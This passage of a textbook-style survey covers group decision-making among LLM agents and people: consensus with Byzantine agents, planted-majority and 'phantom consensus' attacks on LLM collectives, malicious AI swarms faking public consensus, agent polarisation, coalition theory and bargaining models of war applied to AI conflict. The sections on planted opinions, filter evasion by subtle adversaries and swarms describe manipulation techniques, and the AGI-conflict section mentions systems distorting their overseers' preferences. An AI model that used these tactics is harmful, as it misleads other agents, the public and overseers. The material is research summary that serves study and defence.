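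The theorem guarantees that a good procedure exists, but LLM agents that only talk to each other may not find one. Berdoz and colleagues gave each Qwen3 agent in a group a random whole number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to agree on one. In each round, every agent proposed a number, explained it and voted on whether to stop. The discussion ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as a success if all the honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

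With no Byzantine agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Most failures were timeouts. Merely warning the larger model that Byzantine agents might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

When the researchers added one real Byzantine agent to eight honest ones, the success rate fell sharply, although the theorem says a group of nine can withstand two, and the Byzantine agents in this test couldn't send different messages to different members. They kept the group from settling on a number, but rarely got it to settle on a bad one.

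Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tried to fix this with a method from 1980s computer science. Before an agent sees the latest proposals, a filter removes the B lowest and the B highest. If there is one Byzantine agent (B = 1) and the proposals are 20, 22, 25, 27, 30 and 49, the filter leaves only 22, 25, 27 and 30. Whatever number the Byzantine agent sends, the filter either removes it or leaves it between two honest proposals, where it can do less harm.

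The experiments used fifteen honest agents running on the small model Llama 3.2 3B. Without the filter, the groups often failed even with fewer Byzantine agents than the theorem allows, and giving them 30 rounds instead of 10 did not reliably help. With the filter, they agreed almost every time. The designer doesn't need to know exactly how many Byzantine agents there are. When the program always removed six proposals from each end, all ten runs succeeded with zero, two or four Byzantine agents, compared with six, three and two runs without the filter.

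The filter worked even beyond the theorem's limit, because the Byzantine agents in this experiment pushed towards 0 or 50. Anand and Pappas note that subtler agents could get past the filter by naming moderate numbers. The method also needs proposals that a program can sort from low to high, which rules out most plans and written answers.

### Why agents that imitate so easily can fail to agree

Choosing between two visible options is easier than settling on an exact number and agreeing to stop. This may explain why LLM agents failed here but readily copied the majority in other experiments.

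When agents choose between two options, one option usually has a majority that the other agents can copy. When sixteen agents each start with a random number from 0 to 50, they hold about fourteen different numbers on average, so there is often no clear favourite to copy. The agents can get closer together by moving towards the average, but Berdoz and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the group chose a number that an agent had started with. If two agents start at 10 and 20 and both move to 15, they agree, but the run counts as a failure.

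Timing also matters. In the experiments with two options, agents changed their choices one at a time. In Berdoz and colleagues' groups, everyone proposed at once, so two agents could each adopt the other's number and still disagree. These agents also had to recognise that they had agreed and vote to end the discussion, while the researchers' program did this in the experiments with two options.

A designer can remove several of these obstacles by fixing a short list of options, having agents update in turn and using a program to determine when to stop. These choices make stalling less likely, but they also create conditions in which a committed minority can move the group.

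### Faking a majority

An attacker may not need to change anyone's mind if they can make an agent believe that the others have already decided. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that reads the opinions of five others and then gives the final answer. They instructed between zero and five of the others to argue for a particular wrong answer.

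Most of the six models resisted one or two planted opinions, but their accuracy fell sharply when there were three, which made a majority. With five, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. Accuracy also fell further when the arguments were longer or the opponents more capable. A reasoning model, tested separately, had the same weakness.

Following three advisers out of five is often sensible if they judged independently, but here one instruction had produced all three answers. The agent had no way to check this, though it could have given more weight to its own answer on questions it found easy.

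Even vague hints about the others' views can mislead a group. Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Consensus*, gave four copies of a model a case from a field such as banking or hiring, and each copy decided alone whether to approve it, block it or send it for review. The copies then decided again after reading invented comments from colleagues, which hinted at a wrong decision without stating a vote. In a third version, each copy also saw what the other three had really decided at first. The table shows how often four of the nine models tested were right.

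| Model | Alone | After the invented comments | After also seeing the real first decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | 61% | 78% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 58% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 29% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 60% | 56% |

All nine models did worse after the comments. In 47% of the cases given to Qwen2.5 7B, at least three of the four copies answered correctly alone, but at most one did after the comments. When asked what the others privately thought, the models were wrong 56% to 77% of the time. Psychologists call the human version pluralistic ignorance. For example, every member of a committee may dislike a plan and still vote for it because each believes the others want it.

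Neutral comments did much less harm to most models, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the drop. But the misleading comments may have persuaded the agents about the case itself as well as about their colleagues. The recovery is also hard to interpret, because most of the first decisions were right and an agent could improve just by copying them. If most had been wrong, revealing them could have spread the error. Still, recording each member's answer before any discussion takes little effort and lets the group compare what its members thought alone with what they later said in public.

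### AI accounts in public debate

People reading an online discussion often can't check who is behind each account. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn that one operator could use AI to run thousands of accounts that seem to belong to different people. They call such a group a swarm. Each account would keep its own identity and memory, and together they would pursue one goal while varying what they wrote. Older bots were easier to detect because they often repeated the same message.

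The main danger the article describes is "synthetic consensus", in which an operator makes a view look widely shared. A thousand posts from one operator provide no more evidence than one post. Readers who mistake them for independent opinions may change their minds or repeat the view, and then real people add to the false majority.

There is little evidence that faking a majority works on a large scale. Schroeder and colleagues describe the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, which people ran by hand. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the campaign also aimed to spread distrust, and that AI removes the human limits on cost and speed. They also cite laboratory studies in which text from language models changed deeply held beliefs. But those studies tested persuasive text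 rather than fake majorities, and cheaper posts won't necessarily reach more people.

They call the harms "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank posts and earn money. A researcher writing in Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026) goes further and says the threat "is no longer theoretical". Finding a swarm in use would show that someone is trying the tactic, but measuring its effect would require comparing people who saw the posts with similar people who had not.

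The tipping-point experiments do not settle the matter either. An operator would have to add 100 accounts to make up a quarter of a forum with 300 existing members, and 10 million to reach the same share in a country with 30 million users. Centola's participants also met at random and earned money for matching, while people online choose whom to read and gain little by agreeing with strangers about politics. But readers respond to the posts they see, not a headcount, so a few very active accounts, or a ranking system that promotes them, could make a small group look large. On this evidence, a small community that decides by its members' apparent mood is at greater risk than a national electorate.

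Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for suspicious coordination between accounts, which avoids having to judge whether each post is true. But a genuine grassroots campaign can also produce a sudden burst of similar posts, and operators of fake accounts can train them to imitate such a campaign. Exposing a swarm can also add to the harm it does, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may stop trusting the real ones.

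## Factions and coalitions

Many groups divide instead of reaching a consensus, real or fake. They can divide in several ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose a tennis club asks its forty members what next year's fee should be.

If the answers are spread evenly from £100 to £200, the club has a disagreement, which means only that members hold different positions. If half the members say about £100 and the other half about £200, the club is polarised, meaning that opinions cluster around two or more distant positions. Members of a polarised club may still play together happily and vote as individuals.

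Now suppose that all forty want a fee of £150, but the founding members give one another the best courts and have voted together for years to keep newcomers off the committee. The founders are a faction, a lasting subgroup whose members favour one another and act together against other members. If some members want floodlights and others want a new kitchen, they might promise to vote for both projects at the annual meeting and stop cooperating after the vote. They would then be a coalition, a set of agents who agree to act together for a particular decision, whatever their opinions.

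A survey of opinions can reveal disagreement and polarisation. But a researcher has to identify a faction from how members treat one another, and a coalition from what they have agreed to do.

### How averaging can end in two camps

DeGroot's averaging usually ends in agreement. In 1964, the psychologist Robert Abelson noticed that a very broad class of models end in agreement, and asked "what on earth one must assume" to produce the opposed camps that researchers found in real communities.

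One possible assumption is that people ignore views too far from their own. The philosopher Rainer Hegselmann and the mathematician Ulrich Krause explored this idea, called bounded confidence, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (2002). In each round, every agent finds all the opinions within a distance ε of its own, including its own, and moves to their plain average:

x_i(t + 1) = (sum of all x_j(t) with |x_i(t) − x_j(t)| ≤ ε) / (number of such opinions).

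In this model, the weights agents give each other's opinions change as those opinions move, whereas DeGroot's weights stay fixed. Two agents can therefore move into or out of each other's range. Suppose five agents start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, and each listens only to opinions within 0.25 of its own.

| ε = 0.25 | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
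| After one round | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| After two rounds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

C and D start 0.4 apart, which is too far for them to influence each other. C moves down towards A and B, and D moves up towards E. The gap between the camps widens even though nobody dislikes anyone or tries to be different. If the range is 0.45 instead, C and D influence each other and gradually bring the others together.

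| ε = 0.45 | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| After one round | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| After two rounds | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| After three rounds | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| After four rounds | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

With a range of 0.15, no agent hears any other, and all five opinions stay where they are.

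Stubbornness can also keep a group from agreeing. Hegselmann and Krause describe a model by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen in which people always give some weight to the opinion they started with. In one example, four people start with opinions of 25, 25, 75 and 85 and end at 60, 60, 75 and 75. If they gave no weight to their starting opinions, they would all end at 75, because the third person listens to nobody else.

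Homophily, the preference for similar contacts, can also divide a group. It affects whom people meet, whereas bounded confidence affects whose views they take seriously. Under DeGroot's averaging, homophily only delays agreement unless contact stops completely. Suppose a group has two camps, and everyone gives 95% of the weight to their own camp's average and 5% to the other's. The gap between the camps shrinks by a tenth each round, so it halves in about seven rounds. If everyone gives the other camp only 1%, halving the gap takes about 34 rounds. But if people also ignore distant views, the split can become permanent, because the camps' views may never get close enough for either to consider the other's.

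### Do AI agents divide without being told to?

In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) had groups of 1,000 LLM agents discuss a political issue. The agents had no names, ages or backgrounds. Each started with a random position on a five-point scale from left to right, with 40% neutral. In every round, an agent wrote down reasons for its position and chose whether to keep its current partner or take a random new one. It then wrote a message to persuade that partner, and agents updated their positions after reading the messages they received.

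The share of neutral agents fell to 22.5% on party allegiance, 5.1% on an abortion ban and 0.4% on gun control, while the rest formed a left-leaning and a right-leaning camp. By the end, 49% to 88% of interactions were between agents in the same camp. Agents also described their own camp more favourably without being told to. These camps resemble factions, but the experiment didn't test whether a camp's members would act together against the other camp.

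When the researchers assigned the agents' contacts using a random or fixed network instead of letting the agents choose them, one camp came to dominate. Homophily, the tendency to choose similar contacts, may therefore have protected the smaller camp by keeping its members away from a majority they would otherwise have joined.

At first the left-leaning camp was larger, partly because right-leaning agents often contradicted their own positions. The camps became balanced once the agents checked their messages and opinions for consistency, though this may also make them harder to persuade. In groups that had already divided, telling agents to be open-minded reduced polarisation by 11.8%, while letting them hear only from moderate opponents reduced it by about 2%.

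The main experiments used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, though Piao and colleagues got comparable results with other models, including GPT-4o. Yang tested five models from 2026 and found no spontaneous polarisation. In one test, two linked communities started with opposite opinions. With every model, the gap between them shrank to 38–55% of its original size, but it remained when the instructions told agents to favour views that confirmed their own.

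The two studies also disagree about what happens when agents meet opponents. Piao's agents sometimes became more extreme, whereas none of Yang's models moved away from a hostile neighbour's opinion. But Yang's agents couldn't choose their contacts, and when Piao's agents couldn't either, they didn't keep two balanced camps. The results are therefore compatible with the idea that agents divide when they can choose whom to talk to, even if argument alone would bring them together.

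### Polarised or just indifferent?

A group whose average opinion is neutral may be split into two committed camps, or its members may hardly have an opinion. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) distinguished these cases by asking each agent for its vote five times. An agent that always gave the same answer scored +1 or −1, and an agent that wavered scored in between. The researchers then calculated the group's average opinion and its "conviction", the average of the squared opinions.

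| Opinions of four agents | Average opinion | Conviction | State of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | indifference |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 | polarisation |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | consensus |

Researchers ran more than 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents on small models, for eight rounds. The agents discussed either maths problems with two possible answers or political statements. Each agent had its own expertise or personality, and the researchers labelled every link between two agents as friendly or unfriendly.

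Most groups started out indifferent. Conviction then rose for every model and both kinds of question, and the share of groups in consensus grew steadily. The results show how groups moved between the three states, but not how common each state is, because El and colleagues set the cut-offs so that each state covered an equal number of cases.

To explain the movement towards consensus, the researchers fitted an equation like the one for magnets, with separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly links. Friendly links pulled agents together more strongly than unfriendly links pushed them apart. The equation predicted agents' next votes with a balanced accuracy of 75% to 86%, compared with 50% for always predicting no change. On political statements, majorities moved from left to right more often than from right to left. Piao's groups had leaned left, so the direction may depend on the model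 and the questions.

### Persona or interaction?

Many simulations give each agent a persona, a written description of the person it should imitate. If the agents then split into factions, the cause may be their interaction or the personas.

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) of the University of Amsterdam built a small social network with 500 agents running on GPT-4o-mini. They based each agent's persona on a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters. Agents could post about the news, repost and follow one another. Popular posts from strangers filled half of each agent's feed, but the platform had no elaborate ranking algorithm.

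The researchers measured division with the E–I index, where E is the number of links between parties and I the number within them:

E–I index = (E − I) / (E + I).

The index of links between parties runs from −1, when every link stays within a party, to +1, when every link crosses between parties. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, which means 8% of the links crossed. Showing strangers' posts in order of time instead of popularity did not reduce the division, and hiding the agents' biographies made little difference. Promoting posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning helped most, raising the share of crossing links to 13%. Larooij and Törnberg suggested that the problem might lie in the basic design of social media, where emotional reposts determine who gains followers.

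A later study, *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026), casts doubt on that explanation. The researchers kept the platform the same and changed the personas. A full persona might tell an agent that it is a strong Democrat, voted for Joe Biden, loves scientists and hates Donald Trump. They removed the loves and hates first, then the party, and then the vote, but kept each agent's general ideology, main political concerns and personal details.

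When agents had full personas, almost no links crossed party lines. Removing all three kinds of statement brought the share of cross-party links close to the 21.5% that an earlier study had found among US state legislators on Twitter. Removing the statements only from the public biographies that other agents read had little effect, so the division came mainly from how each agent was described in its own instructions.

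Agents with full personas were more partisan than the real respondents even before the agents met. In a questionnaire, the gap between their ratings of their own party and the other party was about 15 points wider, on a 100-point scale, than it was for the real respondents. They gave their own party nearly all the good traits on the list and the other party nearly all the bad ones. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that this happens because a survey records people's views even on matters they rarely think about, while an agent given those answers as a persona treats each one as a standing instruction.

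The researchers then tested whether another interest would weaken the political division. They told half the agents that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it, but the political division didn't change. As the researchers removed political statements, however, the agents began to divide over soccer instead, though never as sharply.

Since the same platform produced both divided and mixed networks, the original simulation is weak evidence that the platform's design causes the division. But these results don't show that the shorter personas are realistic. No version matched all the real-world figures, and those figures came from politicians and their followers, who are not typical users.

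In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network whose users are all LLM agents. The posts were written between April 2023 and May 2024. Most of the agents had a "backstory" that described their personality, but 4,805 had none, so agents with and without a persona can be compared.

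Agents were 1.91 times more likely to follow others whose posts already resembled their own. Over a year, the similarity between linked agents grew about sixfold. It also grew among agents without a backstory, so backstories can't be the only cause. Some of the growth may have come from a drift across the whole platform, because the posts also became easier for a detector to recognise as machine-written.

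These agents were more divided than people by some measures but not others. The table compares human networks from earlier studies with a network of 1,988 agents that had clear political leanings. Assortativity is 0 if links are unrelated to politics and 1 if every link connects two members of the same side.

| Measure | Chirper.ai agents | Human networks |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation score | 0.78 | 0.33–0.42 |
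| Assortativity | 0.13 | 0.58 |

The agents were more polarised than people on the first measure, but they were much less divided in whom they followed. Hashemi and Macy trained a program to predict an agent's political leaning. It scored 64 out of 100 using only the agent's backstory, and 69 when it could also use the posts and opinions of linked agents. The five-point gain may reflect influence, or agents may simply have followed others who already agreed with them.

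Nobody can yet say how much of the division comes from the agents' personas and how much from their interaction. An experimenter would have to record each agent's views before it meets the others, then run the same agents with and without a choice of contacts. Michailidis and colleagues recorded the initial views, and Piao and colleagues compared runs with and without a choice of contacts, but the two studies used different agents.

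### Why a majority can always make a better deal

Members of a coalition may agree on nothing except the deal itself. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have £90 to divide, and any division that two of them support will pass. Ana and Ben agree to take £45 each. Chloe, who would get nothing, offers Ben £60 and keeps £30 for herself. Ben accepts, but now Ana has nothing and can offer Chloe £45.

This can go on for ever, because two of the three people can always gain by changing the division. In any division, at least one person gets some money, and the other two can take that share and split it between them. Even the equal split of £30 each loses to a deal that gives two of them £45. The result is a voting cycle like the one over restaurants, except that this one always arises when everyone wants more money.

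In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, offered a partial solution, which consists of the three divisions in which two people get £45 each. None of these divisions beats another, because the person who belongs to both winning pairs gets £45 either way and has no reason to switch. Every other division gives at least two people less than £45, and those two can do better by pairing up. The solution suggests that two people will split the money equally, but not which two.

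Real groups settle on deals because contracts bind people, bargaining takes time, and anyone who keeps switching sides soon loses everyone's trust.

### How many partners, and how much power?

In 1962 the political scientist William Riker argued that a coalition competing for a fixed prize will be only as large as it needs to be to win, because an extra partner would take a share of the prize without making victory more certain. A coalition that would lose if any member left is called a minimal winning coalition.

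Suppose a parliament has 100 seats and needs 51 votes to pass a law. The Red party has 50 seats, Blue has 49 and Green has 1. Red and Blue form a minimal winning coalition, and so do Red and Green. Riker's argument favours the smaller one, Red and Green. If partners divide the prize in proportion to their seats, Red gets 98% of it with Green but only 51% with Blue.

Riker assumed that parties know exactly how many votes they can count on. When they are unsure, they may want a few extra partners. Parties also care about policy, and many governments either include more parties than they need for a majority or have no majority.

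Green might not accept a share based on its single seat, because Red needs its vote as much as it would need Blue's. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure this kind of power in 1954. It considers every order in which the parties could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, the party that brings the total to 51 seats is pivotal.

| Order of joining | Running total of seats | Pivotal party |
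|---|---|---|
| Red, Blue, Green | 50, 99, 100 | Blue |
| Red, Green, Blue | 50, 51, 100 | Green |
| Blue, Red, Green | 49, 99, 100 | Red |
| Blue, Green, Red | 49, 50, 100 | Red |
| Green, Red, Blue | 1, 51, 100 | Red |
| Green, Blue, Red | 1, 50, 100 | Red |

A party's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of orders in which it is pivotal. Red's is 4/6, and Blue and Green have 1/6 each, although Blue has 49 times as many seats as Green. A similar measure, the Banzhaf index, counts how often a party's departure would make a winning coalition lose. The winning coalitions here are Red with Blue, Red with Green, and all three parties. Red is essential to all of them, while Blue and Green are each essential to one, so Red's share of power is 3/5 and Blue and Green have 1/5 each.

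Small changes in seats can have a large effect on power. If Red won one seat from Blue, it would have 51 and could ignore everyone else.

Both indices treat all alliances as equally possible, but polarisation can make some unrealistic. If Red and Blue will never work together, the only winning coalition left is Red and Green. Both are then essential to winning, so Green has half the power with one seat.

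### Coalitions of AI agents

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested whether LLM agents can sort themselves into stable teams, where no agent would rather join another team or work alone. Across 2,400 trials with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, all old models, whether the agents formed stable teams depended on their instructions.

| Instructions | Stable arrangements |
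|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 41.8% |
| Think step by step | 58.4% |
| Work through a set procedure for comparing teams | 73.2% |

Guo and colleagues argue that consistency matters more than good judgement, because an agent that always prefers the wrong team will stay on it, while one that changes its answer each time may leave. An agent that gives the same answer 95% of the time on each of ten close choices has only a 60% chance of being consistent on all ten.

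An arrangement can be stable even if nobody cooperates. In the study's formula, a team's value is found by taking the best score any member has on each of several skills, averaging those scores, and subtracting a coordination penalty that grows with the team's size. The members share this value equally. In one worked example with three agents, two of them would get 0.10 each as a pair, and all three would get 0.02 each as a team. By the same formula, each would get about 0.3 alone, so the stable outcome is for nobody to team up.

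Another experiment, *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026), simulated the coalition talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, and compared the result with the real agreement. The researchers trained a separate version of one language model on the manifesto of each of the three parties that had formed the government. Each version could also look up passages from its party's manifesto. The version for the largest party, N-VA, also played the *formateur*, the politician who leads the talks and drafts the agreement. The researchers told it to act as a neutral broker and gave it the parties' Banzhaf indices, which measure voting power.

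The agents negotiated each of 22 policy areas for four rounds, and the researchers repeated the simulation three times. A second language model judged that 9.9% of the simulated provisions were in the real agreement, 35.9% were partly in it and 54.2% were absent.

Many of the simulated provisions missing from the real agreement contained invented details, such as a target of 1.15% of national income for education. Of the provisions that the agents made up during the talks, 75% had no counterpart in the real agreement, compared with 47% of those taken directly from a manifesto. The simulation did best on education, where 23% of provisions fully matched, and badly on the budget, where 1% did.

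The researchers also estimated each party's influence by tracing provisions back to the manifestos.

| Party | Share of the coalition's seats | Share of influence in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| CD&V | 27.1% | 31.8% |
| Open Vld | 22.9% | 28.2% |

The three parties had 70 of the 124 seats in the Flemish parliament, where a majority needs 63. They formed a minimal winning coalition, meaning that it would have lost its majority if any party had left. If influence depended only on the power to bring down the coalition, each party would have had a third of the influence. The simulated shares fall between a third and the parties' shares of seats.

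Van Mulders and colleagues fixed the coalition in advance, so the experiment did not test whether AI agents would choose the right partners. The matches are also hard to interpret. The real agreement had been public for years, so the model may have seen it in training. The parties' manifestos would also probably overlap with their agreement even without any talks. Drawing provisions at random from the three manifestos and counting how many match the real agreement would be a useful comparison.

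## Conflict: why agents fight when both would gain from a settlement

Coalition partners bargain over how to share what they can win together, but bargaining sometimes breaks down into a fight. Countries go to war, companies go to court and unions go on strike. These costly conflicts are puzzling because fighting uses up money, time or lives. Both sides would have been better off if they had agreed beforehand on the division that the fight eventually produced.

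Some leaders are irrational, and others start wars whose losses fall on their soldiers and citizens. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) accepted both points but asked why rational leaders who take a war's losses into account would still fight one.

### The bargaining range

Suppose countries A and B both claim a valley. If they fight, A wins the whole valley with probability 0.6, and each country loses the equivalent of a tenth of the valley's value in the war. A can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 of the valley's value from war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better than war for both, because it leaves B with more than 0.3.

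If A wins with probability p and the war costs the two countries c_A and c_B, the bargaining range runs from

p − c_A to p + c_B.

The range of deals that both countries prefer to war is as wide as their combined losses from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. This result assumes that neither country likes gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the disputed valley at any point.

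A good explanation of war has to show what prevents countries from making a deal. Fearon used this model to reject some common explanations that don't. One is that countries fight when they expect to gain more than they lose. In the model, both countries expect a net gain from war, but both would gain more by settling. Another is that no world government exists to stop them. Its absence leaves countries free to fight, but also free to make a deal.

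### Hidden strength and the motive to bluff

Two sides may fight because they disagree about who would win. Suppose fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 0.1 of the disputed good. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts A's chance at 0.5, A will accept no less than 0.7 of the good and B will concede no more than 0.6, so they can't settle. Rational leaders would know that at least one estimate must be wrong, and they could compare what they know. Fearon argues that they often don't because each side has a motive to mislead the other.

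The same motive matters when one side doesn't know how much a war would hurt the other. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that war would do B damage worth 0.3 and a 40% chance that the damage would be only 0.1. If A demands 0.7 of the valley, B will accept either way. If A demands 0.9, B will accept only if the damage would be 0.3, and otherwise they fight, which is worth 0.5 to A on average. The larger demand therefore gives A an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is more than the certain 0.7, even though it brings a 40% chance of war.

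A could ask B about its costs, but B would claim that they were low whether or not this was true. B could instead mobilise its army. This is more convincing than words because it makes war more likely, and a country that feared war might not dare to take that risk.

Fearon finds this problem in the weeks before the First World War. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where it sounded like the "blustering" from St Petersburg that the German foreign secretary had predicted three days earlier.

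Japan had a different reason for silence before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Russia might have compromised if it had known this too, but it had no reason to believe mere claims, and Japan would have spoiled its plan of attack by explaining it.

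Hidden information can't explain every war. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) points out that in the simplest hidden-information models, the two sides would make peace if they knew everything about each other. But Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, and fought once it was confident that he wanted more than it was willing to give. Many civil wars also last for years after both sides have learned how strong and determined the other is.

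Hidden information doesn't always lead to war, either. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and he compares predicting a particular war to predicting a coin toss. In the example above, A would make the same demand whether B's costs were high or low, so whether they fight depends only on B's costs, which A can't observe.

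### When a promise will not hold

Two countries that know everything about each other may still fight if one is growing stronger. Suppose the valley produces an income of 1 this year and 1 next year, and the winner of a war would take both years' income. A war still costs each side 0.1. A would win with probability 0.3 this year and 0.9 next year.

| | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| A gets 0.3 and B gets 0.7 in both years | 0.6 | 1.4 |
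| War this year | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| B gets everything this year, then A gets 0.8 next year | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Both countries prefer the first arrangement to war. But next year A could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from fighting, so it would no longer accept 0.3. B can rely on at most all of this year's income and 0.2 of next year's. That is less than B can expect from attacking now, so it attacks.

If A's chance of winning rose only to 0.6, A would settle for 0.5 next year. B could then get up to 1.5 by keeping the peace and would have no reason to attack. Powell shows more generally that this kind of bargaining fails when power shifts quickly and the shift is large compared with what the two sides save by not fighting.

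In Fearon's account, the declining country fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, whether or not it also fears an attack. A rising country may therefore gain by giving up some of its new strength, if its rival can check that it has done so.

An advantage to striking first can also make promises worthless. Suppose A would win the valley with probability 0.75 if it attacked first but only 0.45 if B did. A could expect 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 of the valley from attacking first, so it won't accept less. B could expect 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 from attacking first, so it will leave A no more than 0.55. No division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that an advantage this large has often caused a war by itself, but thinks smaller ones make other disputes harder to settle.

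### Stakes that cannot be divided

France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over who should become king of Spain, and a throne can't be divided between two candidates. Fearon accepts that stakes that can't be divided could cause a war in principle but doubts that they often do, because countries can pay each other, link one dispute to another or take turns. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out building contracts.

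Powell argues that indivisible stakes are another problem of broken promises. If A and B can't divide the valley, they can hold a lottery that A wins with probability 0.6. On average A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from war. But after the draw, the loser has nothing and could still expect something from fighting, so the lottery works only if something forces the loser to accept the result.

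### What capable AI agents might avoid

Some of these failures depend on human limitations. People can't let others inspect their minds, and governments can't bind their successors, but AI systems might be able to do something like both.

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) looked at whether research specifically on conflict between AI systems would be worthwhile. They were concerned with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which means AI with broadly human abilities or better. The research would add little if such systems avoided destructive conflict simply because they were capable, or because they did what their human overseers wanted. The case for it therefore rests on two premises:

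1. Capable AI systems might still end up in conflicts that are costly for them, or they might not regard those conflicts as costly.
2. Making AI systems do what their overseers want would not be enough to prevent such conflicts, or researchers could reduce the risk even in systems that don't do what their overseers want.

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* defends the first premise but begins with reasons for optimism. An AI system could let a rival inspect a copy of it to see how willing it was to fight. It could also reveal a secret on the condition that the rival had already committed not to exploit it, which would have solved Japan's difficulty in 1904. Two systems could jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry out the terms of a treaty or enforce the result of a lottery.

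AI may be able to start a destructive conflict before it can build these safeguards, which seems the most pressing concern. Nobody can yet reliably read a large language model's intentions from its billions of weights, so offering a copy for inspection would prove little today. A system that stops to make itself easier to inspect may also fall behind its rivals. And there may be no quick way to check how a very complex system would behave in a war, short of running expensive simulations.

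Some systems might also mind fighting less than people do. Suppose A and B are spiteful, and each counts half of the other's losses from war as a gain to itself. This halves each side's net loss from war, and the bargaining range in the first example shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.55–0.65. Clifton thinks a system is unlikely to be spiteful enough to remove the range. But training that rewards a system for beating its opponents, instead of for its own score, could make it somewhat spiteful.

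The second premise is easier to see with countries. An AI system that faithfully represents A in the dispute over the valley still faces a rival that may be bluffing or about to grow stronger. Clifton and colleagues argue against postponing the research until obedient systems exist and can help with it. Even if such systems would consult their overseers before doing anything irreversible, early mistakes may be hard to undo. Developers might settle on designs that can't make credible promises, or the systems might gradually distort their overseers' preferences. For systems that don't do what their overseers want, Clifton and colleagues suggest changing the training early on to make spite and a taste for risk less likely.

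The argument shows that capable systems could fight, but it doesn't establish how likely this is.

### Agents that read each other's code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized how inspection could make a promise credible. In his model, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing its own player's action. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

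Take the two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, who get 2 each for joint silence, 1 each for joint confession and 3 for confessing alone. Suppose each hands in this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, stay silent. Otherwise, confess.*

The programs match, so both suspects stay silent and get 2. If A hands in anything else, B's program confesses and A gets at most 1. Neither suspect can gain by switching, so they cooperate in a single round without a contract or any prospect of meeting again.

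This program is fragile, because one extra space in the other player's code would make it confess. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust kind in 2019. In, say, 5% of cases, it stays silent without looking at the other program. In the rest, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. Each level has a 5% chance of ending the chain with silence, so the chain eventually ends, and every level above copies the silence. A player who always confesses against this program gets 3 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, which averages 1.1, well below the 2 from staying silent.

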